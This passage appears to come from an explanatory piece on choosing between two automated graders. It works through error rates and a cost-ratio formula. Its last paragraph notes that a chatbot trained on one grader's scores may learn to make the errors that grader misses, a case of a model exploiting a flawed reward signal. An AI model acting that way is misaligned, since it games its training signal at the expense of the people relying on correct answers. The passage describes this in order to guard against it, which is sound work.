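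Suppose the school has 2,000 answers to grade, and 100 of them contain a material error like those in the test. The other 1,900 contain only harmless differences, such as spelling mistakes on a comprehension test. If the rates from the test apply, grader A will miss 40 errors and wrongly change the scores of 76 sound answers. Grader B will miss only 15 errors but wrongly change the scores of 380 sound answers. Grader B therefore catches 25 more errors but gives 304 more unfair scores, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is more than 12 times as bad as giving an unfair score.

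In general, let $p$ be the share of answers with a material error, $m$ the share of material errors that a grader misses, and $n$ the share of neutral differences that change its score. If a missed error is $c$ times as bad as an unfair change, grader B is the better choice when

$$c > \frac{n_B - n_A}{m_A - m_B}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} = 0.64\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If 30% of the answers contained a material error, the required value of $c$ would drop from about 12 to 1.5. A school might then prefer B, especially if a teacher reviewed the answers it marked down.

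Using the scorer can also change the share of errors. Students who learn that grader A overlooks certain errors have less reason to avoid them, and a chatbot trained on grader A's scores may make them more often. A developer who chose grader A because such errors were rare would have to measure $p$ again after training the chatbot, and would need human scores to do so because grader A would miss many of the new errors.
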